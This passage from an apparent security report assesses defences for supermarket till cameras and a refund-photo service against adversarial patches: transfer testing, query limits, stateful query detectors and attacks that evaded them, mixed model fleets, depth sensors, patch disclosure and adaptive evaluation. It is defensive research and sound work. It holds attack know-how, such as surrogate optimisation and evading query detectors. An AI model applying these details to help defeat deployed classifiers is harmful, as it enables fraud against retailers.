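None of these studies trained a classifier on patches from several makers and tested it on patches from another, which is the situation the chain is in. It can run that test itself. Each patch in its collection needs a record of who made it, how they made it and which surrogate models they used. The chain then tests the retrained classifier on four groups of patches, always in pictures that were not part of the training:

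| Test patches | What is new | What a low score here would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The training patches | Only the pictures | The training failed |
| Other patches by the same makers | The pattern and perhaps the target label | The model memorised individual patterns |
| Patches by a maker left out of training | The maker's surrogates, pictures and settings as well | The protection is limited to familiar makers |
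| Patches made with a method left out of training | The way of searching for the pattern as well | The protection is limited to familiar methods |

With six makers, the chain trains six copies of the classifier, each time leaving out a different maker's patches. It does the same for methods, such as leaving out every patch that began as a photograph. Patches made with the same public code count as one method, even if their makers don't know each other. Recoloured or resized copies of a file are grouped with the original so that a known patch isn't counted as a new one.

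The chain also needs a comparison copy, trained with random patterns of the same sizes in the same positions. Any covered area in training may make a classifier better at handling covered fruit, as the noise results for YOLOv5 suggest, and the comparison copy separates that benefit from what the optimised patterns add. The share of the protection that carries over to new patches is then

(Rₙ − Cₙ) / (Rₖ − Cₖ),

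where R is the robust accuracy of the classifier trained on real patches, C is that of the comparison copy, and the subscripts n and k stand for new and known patches. Suppose the comparison copy scores 60% on both groups, while the trained classifier scores 90% on known patches and 66% on patches from the maker left out. The share is 6/30, or 20%. Lee and colleagues had no comparison copy of this kind, but if the original detector takes its place, their figures give 3.3/45.9, or about 7%.

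The chain should check the result for each maker as well as the average, since the next popular sticker will come from one maker. It should also choose its training settings without looking at the patches it has set aside, so that they still test the classifier on new patches. If protection carries over to new makers but not to new methods, downloading more patches of the same type won't help much, and the chain should vary the methods it uses to make its own training patches.

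## Controlling access to the model, its answers and the camera's view

Controls on accounts, queries and the model file don't stop a shopper who downloads a sticker, because the shopper needs none of the three. These controls mainly affect the sticker's maker, who has to optimise the pattern on some model, but a maker who works on a surrogate model can avoid most of them. *Input threats*, a guide from the software security nonprofit OWASP, therefore doesn't include query limits, hidden confidence scores or checks for suspicious series of inputs among its defences against transfer attacks.

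| Control | What the maker loses | What the maker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights and architecture secret | Gradients of the real model | Optimise on a surrogate |
| Returning a label without scores | A direct measure of how close a failed attempt came | Learn from the labels, with more queries |
| Limiting queries | Fast trial and error | Work slowly, use several accounts or search offline |
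| Detecting series of similar queries | Many small changes to one picture | Adapt to the detector or search offline |

### Keeping the model secret

The ImageNet-Patch results give a rough idea of how much secrecy protects a model. The patches produced their target label much less often on models that were not used to make them, so a patch made on a surrogate may fail in most of the cases where one made on the deployed model would succeed.

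MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends withholding the architecture and weights of any model in production, and of any model that closely resembles it. It also warns that installing a model on local devices gives attackers more access than running it on a server. The supermarket has 2,000 copies of its model on its tills, and a thief could get the model from a single discarded one. Running the model on a central server would remove those copies, but the tills would stop recognising produce whenever the connection failed.

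Keeping a model secret gives less protection when the supplier has built it on a public one. MITRE notes that organisations often train an open-source architecture on their own data, and that an attacker who knows the architecture can build a more realistic surrogate model. A blog post or research paper by the supplier's staff may be enough to identify the architecture.

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) tests how well secret weights protect a model against attacks developed on public models. The attacker doesn't know the target's weights or training data and can't query it repeatedly, but can choose among 24 public models and 11 attack methods. An undefended ImageNet classifier labelled 80.4% of clean pictures correctly, but 0.0% under the most effective combination of model and method. Secrecy can therefore fail completely, though these attacks made faint changes tailored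 to each picture, so the result doesn't predict how well shared patches would work.

The researchers then trained a classifier on attacks made with three public models, one trained normally, one trained to resist faint changes, and one trained to resist image damage such as blur. The classifier scored 78.6% on clean pictures and 63.0% under attack. The best model trained against white-box attacks scored 63.0% and 36.2%. How the public models had been trained mattered more than their architecture. The supermarket could give training method the same priority when choosing surrogates for its own training patches, although the study didn't test patches.

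Secrecy also leaves makers unsure whether their product works, as with Weckert's shirt and the Berlin police system. But it prevents outsiders from checking the operator's claims, so an operator who relies on secrecy should give independent testers access under contract.

### Hiding scores and limiting queries

Withholding the weights achieves less if anyone can query the model freely. *BB-Patch* (Kumar, Gupta and Buduru, 2024) optimised patches using only a model's outputs and tested them on classifiers that use a dashboard camera to detect distracted drivers. On a ResNet50, the patch lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 51.2%, while a patch made with full access to the model lowered it only to 65.7%. On VGG16, the full-access patch was more effective, lowering accuracy to 60.5%, compared with 75.3% for the patch made from outputs alone.

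Their method uses the model's probabilities to estimate whether each change to the patch helps. A service that returns only a label withholds these probabilities. If users need a measure of confidence, OWASP suggests rounding it or giving a broad range. The protection is partial, because an attacker can vary a picture slightly and see when the label changes, and some attacks need only labels.

A till's list of suggested products can help someone improve an adversarial sticker, even if the till doesn't display probabilities. In the ImageNet-Patch tests, GoogLeNet often ranked the target label among its top five answers but not first. If the till showed shoppers its five best guesses, the sticker's maker could see these near misses and adjust the sticker accordingly. Listing the guesses alphabetically would hide their order but still reveal that "onions" was among them.

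Query limits slow an attacker's search for a patch. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week at one query per minute. OWASP also estimates that making an adversarial patch takes only tens of queries. That seems too low for a shared patch made by queries alone, since the patch has to work across many scenes. Kumar and colleagues used 2,000 pictures to make each patch for their two smaller datasets, so a single pass takes at least 2,000 queries.

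At the supermarket, a patch maker who needs 30 seconds per attempt would spend almost 17 hours at a till to make 2,000 attempts. A phone app that uses the same classifier would remove this obstacle, because a script could upload the pictures. The chain should limit the app's total use as well as use per account, since one person can open many accounts.

### Detecting a series of similar queries

An attacker who searches by trial and error usually sends many versions of the same picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed keeping a record of earlier queries and looking for this similarity. The best-known system of this kind is Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, designed to work as follows:

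1. It rounds the pixel values so that very faint changes disappear.
2. It writes the picture as one long row of numbers and turns every short run of them, such as 50 in a row, into a code. The calculation includes a secret value, so an outsider can't predict the codes.
3. It sorts the codes and keeps the top 50 as the picture's fingerprint.
4. It flags the picture if more than a set number of these codes match an earlier fingerprint.

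Suppose a maker uploads a photograph 224 pixels wide twice, changing only a 50-by-50-pixel patch between uploads. The patch overlaps about 6.6% of the runs, so about 47 of the 50 codes should match. That is above both thresholds used in the analysis, 25 and 40.

In tests on five attacks that normally need thousands of queries, Blacklight detected all five, most within two to six queries. When it rejected every query it flagged, the attacks' success rate fell to 0%, even when attackers continued with new accounts. With the 2019 detector, the success rate was 78% to 100%.

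Later attackers did much better by taking the detector into account. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Query Provenance Analysis* that such attacks succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 87.72% against a similar system called PIHA. Their detector, which examines how a whole series of queries develops, reduced the rate to 4.08%. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) found a further weakness in the way Blacklight compares pictures, described in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. The new detectors in both papers resisted the attacks their developers tried, but Blacklight had also done so in 2020, so later attacks may defeat them too.

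Normal use can also trigger false alarms, because frames from a surveillance camera resemble each other even without an attack. Lee, Fang and Chang therefore also check whether the model's probabilities change in a connected way over time, as they tend to when each query depends on the previous answer. Their method's false positive rate was at most 6%, compared with up to 42% for earlier systems. If the chain checked 1,000 accounts and one belonged to an attacker, a 6% rate would still produce about 60 false alarms.

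The main tests of these detectors used small changes to a single picture, so they don't show how well the detectors would catch somebody testing a patch across many scenes. The detectors also suit uploads better than tills, where every picture has the same tray in the background. In the app, they may also help against model stealing, in which an attacker uses queries to build a copy of the model that would make an excellent surrogate. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes that researchers have proposed similar detectors for this purpose.

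### Using different models across the fleet

To keep one sticker from working in every store, the chain could install one model in half the tills and another in the rest. Take the earlier example, in which a model has a 10% chance of being vulnerable to a new sticker, and the sticker then succeeds in 17% of attempts. If p is the chance that one model is vulnerable and ρ is the correlation between the two, the chance that both are vulnerable is

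p² + ρp(1 − p).

For 10,000 attempts spread evenly over the tills, this gives:

| Models in use | No successes | About 850 successes | About 1,700 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | Not possible | 10% |
| Two, independent | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 | 85.5% | 9% | 5.5% |

The expected number of successes is 170 in every row. Using two models makes the worst case rarer but raises the chance of at least one success.

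The table assumes that shoppers don't know which tills are vulnerable. If they post which stores accept the sticker and everybody goes there, a single vulnerable model is enough for 1,700 successes. With two independent models, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 19%, so the expected number of successes rises to 323, and the mixed fleet would be worse than the uniform one. Installing both models on each till and choosing one at random for every customer would avoid this.

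A better use of two models is to run both on every picture and call an assistant when they disagree. The sticker then has to fool both models into giving the same wrong label. However, if each model misclassifies 3% of clean pictures, up to 6% of honest transactions could end in a disagreement. MITRE describes a case that supports this kind of cross-check. Altered logos got past the part of a commercial phishing detector that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but they didn't get past its other components.

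The benefit depends on how different the models are. Kumar and colleagues made patches on ResNet50, VGG16 or MobileNet and tested each patch on the other two. In every combination, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 64–68% to 34–36%. This suggests that the models' failures are strongly correlated, although the study had no random pattern as a control. A maker can also optimise a patch on several models at once, as Brown and colleagues did, which would raise the correlation.

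One well-trained model may also be better than several specialised ones. In a small example, Sitawarin and colleagues trained four classifiers, each against attacks from a different public model. When the defender picked one of the four at random, using the best possible probabilities, and the attacker also chose optimally, the expected accuracy was 73.0%. One classifier trained on all four kinds of attack scored between 90.4% and 96.3%. These attacks were again faint changes rather than patches, so the chain could run the same comparison with patches before paying to maintain two models.

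### Inspecting the scene and the uploads

Controlling the camera's view directly restricts the person using the sticker. At a till, somebody can put a sticker on the tray, the scale, a bag or the camera itself. Kumar and colleagues consider a driver who sticks a patch on the dashboard camera, where it would appear in every picture. A till can detect stickers that stay in view like this by photographing the empty tray between customers and comparing the photo with a reference picture.

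Staff have to check for a sticker on a shopper's own bag before the shopper leaves. Suppose they inspect 5% of transactions at random and recognise any sticker they see. A shopper who uses a sticker once has a 95% chance of escaping, but the chance that staff miss all of the first 45 uses across the chain is only about 10% (0.95⁴⁵). Random checks are therefore better for discovering that a sticker is circulating than for catching a particular shopper. They don't catch every attack, since MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures* also lists laser pointers and light bulbs, which leave nothing on the bag.

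Online services can search their uploads for the same pattern in pictures from different accounts. Suppose the chain's app gives refunds for photographs of spoiled fruit. Forty customers who use the same sticker will send pictures of forty different kitchens, so a comparison of whole pictures may find nothing. A measure that Lee, Fang and Chang define for query detection fits this problem better:

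D(x, y) = min d(x′, y′),

where x′ is any region of a given size in picture x, y′ is any such region in picture y, and d is the difference between them. Two unrelated kitchens with the same sticker have a small D, but so do two kitchens with the same brand of cereal. The app should therefore treat a match as a reason to look at the picture, not as proof of fraud. The search is also less useful against individual patterns like Swearingen's.

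OWASP recommends deciding in advance which alerts need no action, which need an automatic response and which need a person. Human review is worth its cost when

qL > c,

where q is the chance that the review prevents an error, L is the loss from that error and c is the cost of the review. If a review costs 50 cents, checking a $4 error pays only when q is above 12.5%. For a $50 refund, 1% is enough. The reviewer should see the original picture, because a cropped or repainted version may no longer show the sticker.

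### Adding a second sensor

MITRE recommends checking a camera against independent sensors, ideally of a different kind. The till already has a scale, which a printed pattern can't affect, but it rules out few errors because a kilo of cherries weighs the same as a kilo of onions. A depth camera would help more, because it could show that the supposed onions are only 2 cm wide.

Many depth cameras use two lenses side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, and the distance is

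Z = fB/d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the lenses and d is the shift in pixels. With f = 600, B = 5 cm and a shift of 60 pixels, the object is 50 cm away. The software has to match each point in one picture with the same point in the other, and stripes make this hard because they all look alike. If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour and calculate a shift of 50 or 70 pixels. The object then appears to be 60 cm or 43 cm away.

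The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that a team led by Sara Rampazzi found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The self-driving system behind it calculated that part of the vehicle was closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. A small pattern can be enough, and an ordinary striped fence can cause the same error. The announcement doesn't give success rates. *DepthVanish* (2025) also reports that striped patches misled a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense.

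The Florida team also developed defences. One changes the conventional algorithms so that they recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong distance. Another modifies the AI models instead of just training them on more striped pictures.

Other sensors can also be fooled. University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* (2026) describes how heat sources can hide real obstacles from a thermal camera or create false ones. In *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection*, Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara (2026) fooled a colour camera and an infrared depth sensor together.

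A second sensor is still useful, because there is no particular reason to expect a sticker optimised to change a label to cause a matching error in depth. Suppose a sticker fools the classifier in 1.7% of attempts and the depth check independently misses 10% of those errors. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 17 would succeed instead of 170. If the depth check failed every time the classifier did, all 170 would still succeed. Such shared failures are more likely when both sensors rely on visible light, so the chain should test the camera and the depth check together, including with striped bags.

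### Publishing patches and patch collections

Attackers and defenders can both get a published patch file. MITRE warns that attackers look for research on models similar to their target and for working code, such as the code behind Weckert's shirt. But defenders need the same material for tests like the supermarket's. Without it, they may have to rebuild the attacks themselves, as Wang and colleagues did.

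Whether to release a patch should depend on which model it attacks. The ImageNet-Patch collection was made using old models, so it is of little use to a cheat, but it is valuable to defenders because they can all run the same test. A sticker optimised against the model in a particular till is more dangerous, and few defenders other than the till's supplier and its customers need the file.

Anyone with a printer can use a finished patch file, while using a published description or code takes some skill and a suitable model. For a patch that works on a current product, researchers could publish the success rates, test conditions and control results, but at first share the file only with the manufacturer and vetted researchers. Independent researchers may then struggle to get access, and a single leak would make the file public anyway.

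Telling the manufacturer privately doesn't guarantee a fix. Rampazzi's group reports its findings to the companies concerned, but she doesn't expect to hear back, according to the University of Florida article on thermal cameras. Researchers should therefore set a publication date when they report the problem. A few weeks would be enough for the supermarket, which can update every till in 14 days, but no delay will protect cameras that never receive updates.

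## Testing defences against attackers who know them

For any defence it considers, the supermarket needs to measure how the system performs both against patches already in circulation (the static score) and against patches optimised with full knowledge of the defence (the adaptive score).

### Which score matters for which user

The static score predicts how well the chain's defence will work if a shopper prints an old patch file, while the adaptive score covers a file made to defeat that defence.

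Carlini, Athalye and colleagues write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that non-adaptive tests are of "very limited utility". That judgement is fair for a research paper that claims its defence is robust. A shop has a further reason to run these tests, because its current losses come from patches already in use. But a good score doesn't indicate how long the defence will keep performing that well.

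Suppose static patches succeed at a rate s and an adaptive patch at a rate d, and a share a of N attempts uses the adaptive patch. The expected number of successes is

N [(1 − a)s + ad].

Say the defence has cut s, the success rate of non-adaptive patches, to 0.5%, while d, the success rate of an adaptive patch, is 40%. With 10,000 attempts and no adaptive patch, the chain expects 50 successes. Someone who makes an adaptive patch, uses it once and tells nobody adds less than one expected success. If the maker posts the file and half the shoppers using patches switch to it, the expected total rises to 2,025. The adaptive patch causes most of the successes once its share of attempts exceeds s/(s + d), which is about 1.2% here. One skilled person publishing an adaptive patch is therefore enough to make the adaptive score the one that matters for everybody.

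That person may not even need to study the chain's defence. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) optimised the pattern for a shirt and trousers against three versions of the object detector Faster R-CNN together. One version had no defence, one was trained to resist faint changes, and one used FNC, a filter that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. Two people wore the printed clothes and turned in front of a camera. The clothes hid them from nine defended detectors in 65% to 98% of frames, although the researchers had optimised the pattern against only two of the nine.

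The table compares these clothes with a set made against the undefended detector alone. The LGS defence suppresses areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and IDBD looks for high entropy, as Jedi does.

| Defence | Used in making the second set | Success of clothes made against no defence | Success of clothes made against three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Training against faint changes | Yes | 5.5% | 64.8% |
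| IDBD | No | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| LGS | No | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Jedi | No | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| SAC | No | 96.1% | 96.1% |

LGS and IDBD both looked useful until the makers adapted the adversarial clothes to two other defences. The percentages don't apply to the tills, because only two people took part and an outfit has far more room for a pattern than a sticker does.

*SpaNN* reports a similar effect with ordinary patches. A patch optimised to escape SpaNN also escaped Jedi and another defence, Themis, far more often than the Jedi and Themis papers had reported for attackers who knew those defences. The adapted patch was less effective at fooling the object detector, so optimising a patch to escape a defence can weaken its attack.

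### The 2025 benchmark of patch defences

Researchers usually test defences on patches, models and settings of their own choosing, which makes scores hard to compare across papers. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on 11 defences. They used 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors to make 94 kinds of patch, then pasted these into photographs from INRIA-Person and COCO to create a dataset of 94,000 images.

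The table shows average precision for detecting people, under patches designed to hide them, for the nine defences without certificates. The last column gives each defence's lowest score across all combinations of detector and attack.

| Defence | How it looks for patches | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7 | |
| NutNet | Generative model | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Mismatch with the surroundings | 76.1 | 41.0 |
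| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Sharp changes between pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Adyolo | Trained patch detector | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | Trained segmentation network | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | High entropy | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong signals in the network | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The top three defences perform almost equally well on average, but NutNet's worst result is much better than PAD's. A defence can also do more harm than the patches it removes. YOLOv7 scored 65.1 under attack without any defence, 63.7 with NutNet and 56.5 with DIFFender.

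Zheng and colleagues call this a white-box evaluation because the patches were optimised on the detectors under test. The defences were left out of that optimisation, so the scores are for static attacks. In a separate test, they designed attacks with full knowledge of each defence. PAD remained robust, while SAC was easy to bypass. NutNet, which had scored best against the static attacks, was more vulnerable than DIFFender, which had scored worst.

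Zheng and colleagues explain PAD's result partly by its use of the Segment Anything Model, which is so complex that an attacker struggles to optimise a patch through it. This difficulty is limited evidence of safety because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, another search method may still find patterns that work. The explanation for Jedi and Zmask is more reassuring, because both detect properties that patches seem to need, so suppressing those properties weakens the patch.

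Besides being slow, PAD fell behind several other defences in tests with printed patches, where it often mistook people for patches and removed them.

### How much a static score depends on the patches

The benchmark covers only object detectors. For classifiers, *IAP* tests several attacks against six defences on ResNet-50, using ImageNet pictures with patches that cover 14% of the area. All the patches were made on the undefended classifier, with "toaster" as the target label. The table gives the share of pictures that the classifier labelled "toaster" after the defence had processed them, for patches made with the method of Brown and colleagues and for the paper's own newer attack. DW is an early defence that uses saliency maps, and DiffPAD, like DIFFender, uses a diffusion model.

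| Defence | Brown-style patch | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| DW | 1.4% | 89.8% |
| SAC | 2.7% | 100% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 98.6% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 99.8% |
| Jedi | 46.8% | 78.6% |

Without a defence, both attacks succeeded on at least 99% of pictures. Jujutsu's results ranged from perfect to useless, even though neither attack was optimised against it. A static score therefore applies only to the kinds of patch tested, so the chain should repeat the test when a new kind starts to circulate.

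The newer attack computes a separate patch for each picture, so its success rates don't predict how well a single downloaded sticker would work. They also count only pictures that the classifier labelled "toaster", so Jujutsu's 0.0% doesn't show how often the classifier gave some other wrong answer.

### Static and adaptive scores for the same defence

Zhang and colleagues tested ASD, their defence based on contrast at several scales, against static patches and against adaptive ones designed with knowledge of the defence. The patches were squares meant to hide people from the object detector Faster R-CNN, which scored 37.0 without a defence. ASD raised the score to 83.8 against static patches but only to 58.8 against adaptive ones, so it lost more than half of its benefit. Combined with training against faint changes to the image, ASD scored 93.2 against static patches and 88.0 against adaptive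 ones.

ASD's score of 58.8 is the lowest result from three adaptive attacks. The other two left it at about 72, so a team that had tried only those would have overestimated ASD's score by about 13 points. The attack that worked best against ASD alone kept the patch's contrast low, but the same approach worked worst of the three against the combined defence.

The paper also gives adaptive scores for four of the defences in the benchmark. Both studies used Faster R-CNN and measured average precision for people:

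| Defence | Static score, Zheng and colleagues | Adaptive score, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 37.0 |
| NAPGuard | 85.8 | 47.0 |
| LGS | 80.6 | 24.8 |
| Jedi | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| SAC | 65.8 | 57.7 |

NAPGuard and LGS have the best static scores, so a buyer who looked only at those would have picked one of them. But they have the worst adaptive scores, and LGS did worse under adaptive attack than no defence at all. The static column averages many kinds of patch while the adaptive column uses only one, so small differences between the columns mean little.

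The two papers disagree about SAC, which Zheng and colleagues found easy to bypass. Their different attack methods may explain the disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues computed gradients for SAC and Jedi, they treated each defence as if it passed the picture on unchanged, which ignores how the defence reacts to changes in the patch. A better attack would probably lower both scores, and the same may be true of other adaptive scores.

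### A test protocol

Even researchers who try to attack their own defences often do it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 published defences, nearly all of which had gone through adaptive tests, and got past every one. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, but no single strategy worked against all 13. These defences were mostly meant for faint changes rather than patches, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes the same cycle of defences and successful attacks in its 2026 review. The chain should therefore have people who did not build the defence run the adaptive test, and record how much time they had.

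1. Freeze the defence. The chain records the model, the cropping, every threshold and the rule for calling an assistant. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. If the chain later changes a threshold, it needs a new adaptive test.
2. Measure the static score by repeating the earlier tests of public patches with the defence switched on.
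3. Attack the whole pipeline. The testers get the code, the model and the defence, and an attempt succeeds only if the till charges too little and raises no alarm. The chain may withhold a secret only if it can replace the secret quickly and nobody can infer it from the till's answers.
4. Vary the size and number of patches, along with the picture quality.
5. Report clean accuracy and false alarms for the same settings that produced the attack results.
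6. Keep some patches unseen by everyone who trains or tunes the defence.

In the third step, the testers should optimise each sticker on one set of till pictures and measure it on another. They should try several different attacks, including one that uses no gradients and one developed on a similar model. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends counting a picture as robust only if every attack fails on it. That is a sensible worst case, but a shopper usually has only one sticker. If three stickers each succeed on a different 20% of pictures, this method gives a success rate of 60%, though the best single sticker reaches only 20%. The chain should report both figures, since shoppers could learn from a forum which sticker works on which fruit.

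Patch size can change whether a defence appears to work. In the clothing study, Zhang, Hu and colleagues first tested FNC with square patches. At the usual size, the defended detector scored at least 53.0 against every type of patch, compared with 37.3 without a defence. When the patches were 1.5 times as wide, adaptive patches removed FNC's advantage completely, although the defended detector still scored above 60 against static ones. Testing only static patches at the larger size would have missed this failure. The number of patches made less difference in the benchmark, where going from one static patch to three lowered NutNet's score on YOLOv3 from 87.4 to 82.1.

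Poor picture quality can help the attacker. When *The Unseen Adversaries* added random noise to images with ImageNet-Patch patterns, the share of images that received the attacker's label rose from 7.0% to 27.7% on ResNet-50 and from 4.5% to 30.7% on MobileNet-V2. Noise alone would rarely produce that label. The chain's tests should include pictures from its darkest stores and oldest cameras.

To account for false alarms, Carlini and colleagues suggest a ROC curve, which plots the share of attacks caught against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The chain can then compare defences at a false positive rate its staff can handle. Even a rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 false alarms in a million transactions. Harmless patterns can be a particular problem. When rendered figures wore random textures, SAC lowered Faster R-CNN's score from 88.5 to 48.5 without any attack.

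The choice of unseen patches matters too. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, accuracy on new patterns averaged 76.9% but ranged from 73% to 84%, depending on which pattern the researchers had used for training. Zheng and colleagues also retrained three defences on their dataset and tested them on two kinds of patch from outside it. On one kind, SAC's score rose from 4.2 to 71.3 but Adyolo's only from 18.3 to 22.4, so the same dataset can help one defence far more than another.

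### Signs of a misleading evaluation

A supplier may offer the chain test results instead of access to the system. Carlini and colleagues list many warning signs, including the first four here:

| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Larger patches don't succeed more often, or even a patch over almost the whole picture fails | The attack is faulty, because such a patch should reduce the classifier to guessing |
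| An attack without gradients beats one that uses them | The defence makes gradients misleading, and the weakness remains |
| Doubling the number of optimisation steps raises the success rate | The testers stopped too early |
| The adaptive patch does worse than an old public patch | The testers designed the adaptive attack badly |
| "White-box" means access to the classifier but not to the defence | The score is static |
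| The results show only how accurately the defence locates patches | Locating patches well doesn't guarantee good answers: NAPGuard located them best in the benchmark, but NutNet left attackers the lowest success rate |
| The results contain only averages | One kind of patch may still work: PAD's lowest score was 35 points below its mean |

A defence can pass all these checks and still be ineffective, as Carlini and colleagues warn about their own list.

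### What certificates settle without an adaptive test

As with the traffic signs, the adaptive score on the test pictures is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under the best attack found so far. More work on attacks can lower the upper limit but not the certified accuracy.

The proof covers only the pictures that the chain checked. Carlini and colleagues call this a key limitation, because a defence needs to work on new pictures. If 621 of 1,000 randomly chosen till pictures have certificates, about 62% of similar future pictures should have them too, give or take three percentage points. A new product or camera makes that estimate unreliable.

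The chain still has to test stickers that are larger or more numerous than the certificate covers, and measure clean accuracy and false alarms. It should also run a short attack within the certified limits. If that attack changes the classifier's answer on a certified picture, the software or the proof contains a mistake.

A static comparison can make certified defences look worse than they are. In the benchmark's test with one patch on YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for object detectors, scored 69.2, compared with 87.4 for NutNet. An adaptive patch could lower NutNet's score by an unknown amount, but ObjectSeeker's guarantees would still hold for any patch within their limits. ObjectSeeker's computing time grows exponentially with the number of patches its guarantees cover.

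## Combining the measures and responding to a new patch

Suppose the supermarket's supplier also runs a refund service for many shops. Customers upload a million photographs of spoiled food a day. An image classifier labels each one, and the service pays if the label matches the complaint. A sticker that makes the classifier label any picture "mouldy strawberries" would earn its user a refund. The average refund is $6, and 2% of claims are for more than $50. On an ordinary day, ten of the million pictures contain a patch.

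### Choosing measures for a million uploads a day

Even if every patch worked, ten average refunds would cost the service only $60 a day, so it has little reason to pay for expensive permanent defences. A million pictures a day is 11.6 per second. A defence that takes t seconds per picture therefore keeps 11.6 × t graphics cards busy, with no allowance for peak hours:

| Defence | Time per picture | Graphics cards needed |
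|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained against patches | None added | 0 |
| SAC | 0.044 s | 0.5 |
| PatchCleanser, fast setting | 0.079 s | 0.9 |
| DisPatch | 0.32 s | 3.7 |
| PatchCleanser, robust setting | 0.672 s | 7.8 |
| DIFFender | 12.2 s | 142 |
| PAD | About 30 s | About 350 |

The table is only a rough guide because the studies used different computers, and the times for SAC, DIFFender and PAD come from the object detector benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. At $2 per card-hour, the robust setting of PatchCleanser would cost about $370 a day to prevent at most $60 in losses. The same expense would be negligible for a service that screened parcels for weapons.

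Patch size is harder to limit here than at a till. A customer can hold the phone close to the sticker until it fills a quarter of the picture, or paste the pattern in digitally and avoid the losses from printing. A certificate for patches of up to 2% doesn't cover either customer if the patch is larger than that. The service could reasonably combine four measures:

- It trains the classifier against patches of many sizes, which adds no time per picture.
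- It runs a fast patch detector on every upload.
- It uses PatchCleanser's label for the 20,000 claims above $50, which takes one card less than four hours a day.
- It runs a slower, more general patch detector on a random 1% of uploads.

Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, propose a similar combination of fast and slow checks for object detectors. Their fast check greys out the 15% of pixels that contribute most to the label "person". It takes about 85 milliseconds and made the person detectable again in 46 of 50 attacked pictures, but they then built a patch that evades it. Their slower check looks for a person who is detectable in a small part of the picture but not when the software examines a larger part. They suggest running this check on samples to catch unknown attacks.

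Sampling detects a popular patch much sooner than a rare one. If the slow check catches 90% of the patched pictures it sees, a 1% sample finds one about every 11 days when ten arrive per day, and four or five a day when 500 arrive. The refund service can tolerate slow detection of a rare patch because its serious losses would come from a patch that spreads. At 5,000 patched pictures a day, it could lose up to $30,000 daily.

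### When nearly every alarm is false

Let π be the share of pictures that contain a patch, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

With ten patched pictures in a million and a detector that catches 90% of them, the refund service gets:

| False positive rate | Real alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real | Cost of review at 50 cents each |
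|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.09% | About $5,000 |
| 0.1% | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% | About $500 |
| 0.01% | 9 | About 100 | 8.3% | About $55 |

Nine average refunds are worth $54. At a false positive rate of 1%, the service would spend $5,000 a day on review to save that amount, while at 0.01% it would roughly break even. Reviewers who see one real patch in 1,100 pictures may also stop looking carefully.

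Automatic rejection costs less in wages but inconveniences more customers. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the service would turn away about 1,100 honest people for every attacker it caught. Even at 0.01%, it would turn away 11. A milder response is to ask for another photograph from a different angle, which takes an honest customer less than a minute. An attacker can photograph the sticker again, so a person should review any claim that raises a second alarm.

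These figures change greatly during an outbreak. With 5,000 patched pictures a day, the detector with a 1% false positive rate raises 4,500 real alarms and about 9,950 false ones, so 31% of alarms are real. With a 0.01% rate, 98% are real, which makes automatic rejection much easier to justify. The service should therefore keep estimating how common patches are and decide in advance when to switch from review to rejection.

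The table assumes that the detector still catches 90% of patches after the service raises its threshold to reduce false alarms, but a detector usually misses more patches at a higher threshold. Requiring two detectors to agree also reduces false alarms. If each catches 90% of patches, has a false positive rate of 1% and errs independently, together they catch 81% of patches and wrongly flag 0.01% of clean pictures. But their errors may not be independent, because a colourful leaflet can trigger both. If the second detector also flags a fifth of the clean pictures that the first one flags, the combined false positive rate is 0.2%, or 2,000 false alarms a day.

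To confirm a false-alarm rate below 0.01%, the service needs about 30,000 clean pictures with no alarms. It receives that many in 45 minutes, but it should draw them from the whole year to include seasonal packaging. Because patches are rare, it can treat ordinary uploads as clean and have a person check only the ones that trigger an alarm.

### Matching known patterns

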